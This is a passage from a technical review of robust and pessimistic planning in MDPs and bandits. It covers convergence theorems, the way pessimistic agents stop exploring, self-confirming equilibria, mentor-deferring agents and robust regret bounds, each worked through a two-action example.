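Ramani replaces L1 convergence with weak convergence, meaning that the average of every bounded continuous function converges. Observed frequencies converge to the true probabilities in this sense. The model must then be continuous, because otherwise a tiny shift in demand could cause a jump in cost. The theorem requires bounded, continuous costs, next states that vary continuously with the state, action and random disturbance, and a compact set of actions that varies continuously with the state. If the radius goes to zero, and a small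 distance implies closeness in the weak sense, then with probability 1 the robust and out-of-sample values converge to the true optimal value in every state.

The argument compares the true and robust versions of value iteration, both starting from zero. After $t$ rounds, each is within $R\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$ of its final value. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, 88 rounds bring this bound below 0.001. It is then enough to show that, for any fixed number of rounds, the robust values converge to the true values as the sample size grows. They do because every distribution in the shrinking set converges to the true distribution. Ramani also shows that if the robust actions in a state converge along some sequence of sample sizes, their limit is an optimal action.

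When there are infinitely many policies, the robust policy may never become exactly optimal, however much data is collected. For example, a manager who can order any quantity of stock has suboptimal choices that lose arbitrarily little compared with the best one, so the robust order may approach the best order without ever reaching it.

These limits have little to do with coverage. A KL ball, for example, excludes outcomes missing from the data, so it never contains a continuous distribution of demand. Yet when demand is bounded, the KL divergence meets the requirement for convergence, and both values still approach the optimum.

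For a rate, Ramani also needs costs and dynamics with bounded slopes. A small difference between two states must not grow by a factor of $1/\gamma$ or more per period. Simple inventory models satisfy this, because one extra unit on the shelf today is at most one extra unit tomorrow. With a Wasserstein set and a disturbance with $m \ge 3$ components, the sample size for a loss of $\epsilon$ is then of order

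$$\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon\,(1-\gamma)^2}\right)^m.$$

With five components and $\gamma = 0.9$, the discount factor alone contributes $10^{10}$. The values still converge here, but a planner could not assume they are close to their limit.

If the planner acts under a different distribution from the one it sampled, the loss bound has an extra term proportional to the distance between the two distributions. More data does not reduce this term.

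### When the models converge but the values do not

A robust policy is also optimal for the ordinary MDP in which each state and action has the distribution in the ball that is worst for the robust value $\hat v$. Because $\hat v$ also solves this MDP's Bellman equation, ordinary dynamic programming gives the same value and the same policy. As the ball shrinks, these MDPs converge to the true one, so theorems about converging models are relevant to robust planning too.

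Kara, Raginsky and Yüksel (2020), in *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control*, study whether policies that are optimal for the converging models do well in the true model. They do for discounted costs, under continuity conditions much like Ramani's, but those conditions are not enough for long-run average costs.

In their example, the true state stays at 0 forever, while in the $n$-th model it moves up by $1/n$ every period. The cost is the distance from 0, up to a maximum of 1. The models converge to the truth, where the average cost is 0, but in every model the cost eventually reaches 1 and stays there, so the average cost is 1. Discounting removes the problem because the total discounted cost is at most $\gamma/(n(1-\gamma)^2)$, which goes to 0 as $n$ grows. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this bound is 0.09.

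The same thing can happen to a robust planner in a problem with only two states. A working machine earns 1 per period, and a broken one earns nothing and stays broken. The true probability of a breakdown is zero, but an L1 ball of radius $\psi$ allows a probability of up to $\psi/2$ per period. For any $\psi > 0$, the machine eventually breaks in the worst case, so the worst-case average reward is 0 while the true average is 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\psi = 0.01$, the discounted worst-case value is 9.57, close to the true value of 10.

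Kara and colleagues recover convergence for average costs by adding conditions such as uniform ergodicity, under which the effect of the starting state fades at a guaranteed rate. A machine that can break permanently violates this condition, so a planner who cares about the long-run average should check for states the process can't leave before relying on a shrinking radius.

### What plug-in planning cannot guarantee

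Ramani notes in the dissertation that plug-in values also converge, so the case for pessimism must depend on how it performs with finite samples. In Ramani's counterexample, the plug-in forecast is safe only about half the time. The example uses costs, so a forecast is safe if it is no lower than the true cost. A single random draw, 0 or 1 with equal probability, determines the cost of each action. One action costs 12 after a 0 and 2 after a 1, for an average of 7. The other costs 8 after a 0 and 4 after a 1, for an average of 6.

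If a share $\hat q$ of the recorded draws are 1, the plug-in planner expects costs of $12 - 10\hat q$ and $8 - 4\hat q$, and chooses the smaller. There are three cases:

- If $\hat q$ is at most 1/2, the planner takes the cheaper action and forecasts a cost of 6 or more, which is safe.
- If $\hat q$ is between 1/2 and 2/3, it takes the cheaper action and forecasts less than 6.
- If $\hat q$ is 2/3 or more, it takes the dearer action and forecasts 5.33 or less, when the true cost is 7.

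The forecast is therefore safe exactly when at most half of the draws are 1. For an odd number of draws, the probability of this is 50%, by symmetry. An even number of draws can split equally, which raises the probability, but only to 54% with 100 draws. The policy is still reliable, since after 100 draws the planner picks the costlier action in fewer than one record in 2,000.

A robust planner with a 95% L1 set would also pick the lower-cost action in nearly every record of 100 draws. When half the draws are 1, it forecasts a cost of 6.59 after 100 draws and 6.06 after 10,000. Its loss and margin both go to zero as the sample grows, and its forecast is safe with probability at least 95% at each sample size.

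The counterexample is an argument against the plug-in forecast, not the plug-in policy. A planner could choose the plug-in policy and then compute its worst-case value over the ambiguity set, which is a safe estimate for any policy. The robust policy is the one with the highest such estimate.

Whether the robust policy also earns more at a given sample size depends on the problem. In the two-action example with 100 trials, the plug-in planner wrongly takes the safe action in 2% of records, while a planner with the L1 coverage radius does so in 92%. If the risky action really succeeded only half the time, the plug-in planner would wrongly take it in 1.8% of records and the robust planner almost never would. In this example, the coverage radius therefore prevents a rare mistake but makes the opposite mistake very common. All these error rates go to zero as the trials accumulate.

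A smaller radius can better balance low loss against a robust value that the policy reliably earns. Ramani's dissertation tests L1, reversed KL and Wasserstein sets on a random MDP with 30 states and 10 actions, at $\gamma = 0.9$. With 30 samples per state and action, some radii kept the average loss below 5% while the policy earned at least its robust value in nearly all of 100 runs. Once the policy did so in every run, a larger radius only increased the loss. The L1 radius for 90% coverage at that sample size is 1.76, close to the maximum of 2.

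## When a pessimistic agent stops collecting the data it needs

Convergence to the optimal policy requires continued observations of every action. An agent that learns only from its own choices stops getting observations of any action it stops taking. In the two-action example, the risky action has a worst-case value of 1.6 under the L1 coverage radius after seven successes in ten trials, so the agent takes the safe action and earns 6. This adds no trials of the risky action, so the radius stays the same and the agent makes the same choice in every later round. It earns 1 less per round, on average, than it would under the optimal policy. Its forecast of 6 is exactly right, so its observations never contradict it.

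A better record would not have helped, because even after ten successes in ten trials the worst-case value is only 4.6. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that most work on robust MDPs assumes approximately correct transition probabilities are available. To obtain them, someone must already have observed every failure the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

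### Why undervaluation lasts

An agent that overvalues an action takes it, sees the results and corrects the mistake, but if it undervalues the action, it doesn't take it and so gets no new results to correct its estimate.

Even an agent with no pessimism has this problem. Suppose a plug-in agent starts with seven successes in ten trials and takes the risky action whenever the observed success rate is above 0.6. If the true rate is 0.5, it stops taking it after about a dozen more trials on average. If the true rate is 0.7, it should continue, but there is a 36% chance that a run of failures will bring the observed rate down to 0.6 or below, after which the agent never tries the risky action again. Averaged over all possible records of the first ten trials, the chance of ending up with the safe action permanently is 49%, compared with 100% for the agent with the L1 coverage radius.

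Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, study the same effect among customers who read earlier reviews to choose between two products. Each customer picks the product that looks better and ignores the value of their own review to later customers. If the products are close in quality and each starts with $N_0$ reviews, the probability that nobody ever buys the better one is at least of order $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. This holds whether customers compare plain averages or subtract a margin for uncertainty. The margin can be any size, provided $N_0$ is large enough for it. Pessimism does more damage in the two-action example, because only the risky action is uncertain and so the margin is subtracted only from its estimate.

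Optimistic exploration uses the same ambiguity sets but values each action under the best distribution in the set. After seven successes in ten trials, the optimistic value of the risky action is 10, so the agent takes it. If the true and observed success rates are both 0.5, the agent stops when the highest success rate in the set falls below 0.6. With the L1 radius, this happens at 289 trials, the same number that a pessimist needs to accept the action at an observed rate of 0.7. The optimist has by then lost 1 in each of 279 rounds and loses nothing more, whereas the pessimist's loss continues indefinitely.

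Optimism does better in this comparison only if the agent is patient. At $\gamma = 0.98$, losing 1 per round forever gives a total discounted loss of 50, while losing 1 in each of the first 279 rounds gives 49.8.

A mildly optimistic agent can also stop collecting the data it needs. Banihashem and colleagues prove that if the confidence level stays fixed as the number of rounds grows, the agent still abandons the better product with a fixed positive probability. The standard optimistic algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), avoids this by widening its confidence intervals with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

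### Shrinking the radius by the clock

A schedule based on the visit count, such as $C\,n^{-\eta}$, cannot free the pessimist, because the count stays at ten.

A radius that depends on elapsed time keeps shrinking even when the agent collects no new data. Suppose the agent uses the L1 formula with the number of rounds $t$ in place of the visit count. After 289 rounds the radius falls below 0.2, the worst-case value of the risky action rises above 6, and the agent tries it, although it still has data from only ten trials. If the true success rate is 0.7, a set of this radius built from ten trials has only a 70% chance of containing it, so the agent takes the risk without the guarantee of almost 99% per action that the formula was meant to provide.

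The forced trial may also not be enough to show which action is better. If it fails, the observed rate drops to 7/11, and the radius is not small enough for another trial until about round 2,180. A second failure lowers the rate to 7/12, below 0.6, and the agent never tries again. As the radius goes to zero, the agent's choices approach those of the plug-in rule, so from this record it has the same 36% chance as that rule of permanently abandoning the better action. If the first ten trials contain six successes or fewer, which happens 35% of the time, the shrinking radius never forces a trial.

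### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Economists call a stable pattern of this kind a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent does what is best given its beliefs, and its beliefs agree with everything it observes while acting that way. Its beliefs can still be wrong about actions it does not take.

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, combine this idea with ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities. In their main example, a player repeatedly meets opponents from a large population and can take a sure payoff, say 1.25, or play one of two games in which the player tries to match the opponent's choice of heads or tails. The low-stakes game pays 2 for a match and 1 otherwise, and the high-stakes game pays 4 or 0. If opponents choose heads half the time, the games pay 1.5 and 2 on average.

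A player who always takes the sure payoff learns nothing about the opponents. Its worst case is 1 in the low-stakes game and 0 in the high-stakes game, so an extremely cautious player never leaves the low-stakes game. A player who has settled on the low-stakes game knows that it is worth 1.5 but has no such knowledge of the high-stakes game, so it stays if it is cautious enough. A Bayesian who maximizes the expected payoff would switch, because betting on the likelier side of the high-stakes game has an expected payoff of at least 2, whatever the Bayesian believes about the share of heads.

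Battigalli and colleagues prove that more ambiguity aversion never removes a self-confirming equilibrium and can add new ones. An agent that keeps using one strategy eventually learns its average payoff, so the value it assigns to that strategy no longer depends on its caution. The value it assigns to an untried strategy falls as caution grows. A familiar strategy that is best for a less cautious agent is therefore also best for a more cautious one with the same beliefs. Wrong beliefs that a neutral agent would have tested can then last forever. The theorem shows which patterns can persist, but not how often agents fall into them.

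The agents in this model care only about the current payoff, so they place no value on information. They also cannot commit to choosing at random. If they could, a coin toss between heads and tails would guarantee an expected payoff of 2 in the high-stakes game, and Battigalli and colleagues show that ambiguity aversion would then add no equilibria. Randomizing doesn't help in the two-action example, because every mixture of the two actions has a worst-case value between 1.6 and 6. In that example, the pessimist behaves like a Bayesian who believes the risky action succeeds 16% of the time. Such a Bayesian would be trapped too, but few would hold that belief after seeing seven successes in ten trials.

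The trap disappears if what an agent observes doesn't depend on what it does, as when an investor can follow a share price without owning the share. Battigalli and colleagues show that every self-confirming equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent does best given how the others actually behave.

### Learning about one action from another

An agent can also escape if trying one action reveals something about the others. Sun, Qi and Shen (2025), in *Online MDP with Prototypes Information*, give the agent a list of candidate transition models, called prototypes, one of which is correct. A hospital planning its cancer screening, for example, might have one model from local data and another from a national institute. The problem runs in episodes, and each episode passes once through each of $L$ layers of states. At the start of an episode, the agent does the following:

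1. In each layer, find the state-action pair with the most visits.
2. Remove every prototype whose prediction for that pair is too far from the observed frequencies in L1 distance. The limit shrinks like one over the square root of the visit count.
3. Build a rectangular ambiguity set from the remaining prototypes.
4. Compute the robust policy by working backwards from the last layer, and follow it for the episode.

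With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true model stays in the uncertainty set in every episode, so the robust value is always a safe estimate of the return, however little data the agent has seen.

The method depends on an assumption about how the prototypes differ. If a prototype is within $u$ of the truth at one state-action pair, it must be within $cu$ at every other pair in the same layer, for some constant $c$. After $t$ episodes, at least one pair in a layer with $S_l$ states and $A$ actions has $t/(S_l A)$ visits, whatever the agent did. The surviving prototypes must be close to the truth at that pair, and by the assumption they are close everywhere else in the layer, including at actions the agent has never taken. Their error shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$. Adding up the losses gives a bound on the regret, the total shortfall from the true optimal policy over $T$ episodes:

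$$\text{regret} \le L^2 c\,\sqrt{4\,T S A \log\frac{3LT}{\delta}}.$$

Because this grows like $\sqrt T$, the average loss per episode goes to zero.

Suppose both actions in the two-action example pay 10 or nothing, with success rates of 0.6 for the safer action and 0.7 for the risky one. The only other prototype has rates of 0.55 and 0.5. The worst-case values are 5.5 and 5, so the agent starts with the safer action. After about 384 rounds, the difference between 0.6 and 0.55 is two standard deviations. Once the agent has enough evidence to drop the other prototype, it switches to the risky action, which it has never tried.

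In the original example, the safe action always gives a reward of 6, so every prototype predicts its outcome perfectly. The assumption would then force all prototypes to make the same prediction for the risky action as well. It therefore excludes problems with such a trap, so the regret bound does not apply to them. Sun and colleagues say that designing efficient robust algorithms without such structure is still an open problem.

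They also prove that only the true prototype survives after a finite number of episodes. Their formula for that number is inversely proportional to $h$, the smallest L1 gap between a wrong prototype and the truth. An error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ takes time proportional to $1/h^2$ to fall below $h$, so the formula gives too few episodes when the gap is very small.

The experiments used a grid of 20 states with two moves, whose success probabilities the agent did not know. Sun and colleagues compared their method with UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm that does not use prototypes, and with a plug-in variant that assumes the prototype nearest to the data is correct. When the prototypes were separated by a fixed gap, as the assumption requires, the robust method learned much faster than UCBVI and did best at the beginning. With four random prototypes, it outperformed both for the first 2,000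 episodes and fluctuated less. With ten, it outperformed UCBVI for about 400 episodes, but UCBVI was slightly ahead after 2,000.

The random prototypes were meant to violate the assumption, but they almost certainly differ in the success probabilities of both moves, so data on either move help distinguish them. None of the tests includes a safe action that has the same transition probabilities under every prototype.

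### Asking a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent gets its missing data from a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent is Bayesian and has a countable list of possible worlds, which need not be MDPs. It ranks them by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a share $\beta$ of the total, such as 95%. Its pessimistic policy has the best worst case over these worlds. Before each action, it decides whether to defer:

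1. Draw one world and one model of the mentor's behaviour from the posterior.
2. Compute what the mentor would earn in that world.
3. Defer if this exceeds the pessimistic policy's worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the worst-case value is zero.

With probability 1, the value of the pessimistic policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The proof requires the agent's lists of candidate worlds and mentor policies to include the true ones. The agent remains pessimistic because $\beta$ never changes, but the worlds it keeps become more alike, though only in the consequences of policies that it or the mentor actually follows.

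In the two-action example, a mentor who tosses a fair coin between the actions earns 6.5 on average. With rewards divided by 10 to fit Cohen and Hutter's scale, the mentor's advantage over the safe action is 0.05. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, as they suggest, an agent that estimates this advantage correctly defers to the mentor in one round in 40 on average. The mentor takes the risky action in half of those rounds. As long as the agent prefers the safe action, the agent's value stays below the mentor's, so these trials continue until it prefers the risky one. But if the mentor always takes the safe action, the agent can do the same forever and still satisfy the theorem.

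The limit is therefore somewhere between the mentor's value and the optimum. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent can outperform the mentor. When a mentor picks heads or tails with equal probability and heads gives twice the reward, the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run.

Their safety theorem uses the trap deliberately. Let $E$ be any event that has never happened, and suppose the list includes a world $\mu_E$ that matches the true world $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then pays nothing forever. No data can separate the two worlds before $E$ occurs, so $\mu_E$ keeps a fixed share of the true world's probability. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always takes $\mu_E$ into account and avoids $E$. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

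$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world and $c_E$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$ divided by $w(\mu)$. For $w(\mu) = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.1$, keeping this below 5% requires $\beta = 0.99995$. Such an agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take. It avoids unprecedented disasters for the same reason that it misses unprecedented improvements.

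The method is intractable except for very simple lists of worlds, and Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long learning takes. They note that regret bounds are impossible in general environments, because a single action can do irreversible harm.

### Exploring on a budget

If no single trial can do lasting harm, the agent can give up some of its reward to explore. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) does this for repeated choices among $K$ actions, starting from existing data. In each round, the algorithm explores by taking the most optimistic action if, with high confidence, its total reward would still stay above a benchmark. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest worst-case value.

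Suppose the agent in the two-action example wants to be confident of earning at least 5.9 per round on average. Each round then adds 0.1 to its budget. After ten trials, another trial could lose 4.4, the difference between 6 and 1.6, so the agent has to save for 44 rounds. Each result narrows the uncertainty set and reduces the possible loss from the next trial. If the observed success rate stays at 0.7, the agent has made about 80 trials by round 640, and from then on its budget allows the risky action in every round. This calculation leaves out the extra allowance for recomputing the radius after each trial. An agent that knows it has more than 640 rounds ahead can use the budget from later rounds in advance and explore at once.

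Sentenac and colleagues prove that pure pessimism can lose an amount proportional to the number of rounds. Their proof uses a problem in which the best action has the fewest trials and the rewards of all the others are certain, as in the two-action example. Optimism loses an amount of order $\sqrt{KT}$ over a long run of $T$ rounds, but over a short run with an uneven record it can do much worse than the policy that collected the data. The budgeted algorithm comes close to the better of pessimism and optimism over both short and long runs. Its parameter $\alpha$ sets the size of the budget. A larger $\alpha$ weakens the guarantee relative to the old policy but reduces the extra loss from delayed exploration, which is proportional to $1/\alpha$.

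Data from other agents can replace exploration. If one user in a hundred tries the risky action and everyone sees the results, a pessimist who never experiments gets the 279 missing trials within 27,900 rounds. Banihashem and colleagues show that a small share of optimistic customers can protect all the others this way. The pessimist has to assume that the action would work as well for it as for the people who chose to try it.

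### When the worst case is the standard of success

In all of these methods the agent aims for what it could earn under one fixed, true model. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use a different benchmark, in a setting that goes back to *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). A model here assigns each action a convex set of outcome distributions, and nature may choose a different one in every round, even in response to the agent's past actions. A household robot might predict objects with fixed probabilities but people only to within such a set. If $f^M(a)$ is the worst expected reward of action $a$ under model $M$, the regret over $T$ rounds is

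$$T\,\max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Bigr],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and nature behaves as badly as $M$ allows. The agent doesn't know $M$ and has to learn it.

Suppose the true model allows the risky action's success rate to be anything from 0.55 to 0.85 in each round. The risky action's worst-case value is 5.5, so an agent that always takes the safe action has no regret, even if the success rate turns out to be 0.7 in every round and the agent could have earned 7 from the risky action.

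Under this benchmark, an agent can still be too cautious. Several models can be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all of them must earn about as much as the most favourable one guarantees. If the agent's list includes a model in which the success rate is always at least 0.65, and that model is true, the agent must average about 6.5. If the list includes a fixed rate of 0.7 and that is correct, it must average about 7. The agent therefore still has to explore, and the trap counts as a failure whenever a more favourable model on the list is true.

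The usual benchmark in adversarial problems is the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy reject it because in some robust MDPs the regret against it must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Against their own benchmark, they obtain a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ for $T$ episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. With rewards on the same scale, the new bound is smaller only after about $S^7A$ episodes, or 2.6 billion for 20 states and two actions.

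Their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a polynomial-time method with regret of order $\sqrt T$ for a special case in which outcomes are vectors in a ball and each model consists of linear constraints on their average. They also prove that several small generalizations are NP-hard.

In a simpler version of their method, the agent explores while planning for the worst case. It starts with a very small set of average outcomes it considers possible and enlarges the set only when observations fall outside it. It takes the action with the best worst case over this set, or any action for which the set contains no possible outcome. Because the set starts out too small, its worst cases tend to be too favourable, so the agent overvalues the actions it knows least about and tries them. A coverage-based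 planner starts with a set that is too large, so it avoids these actions.
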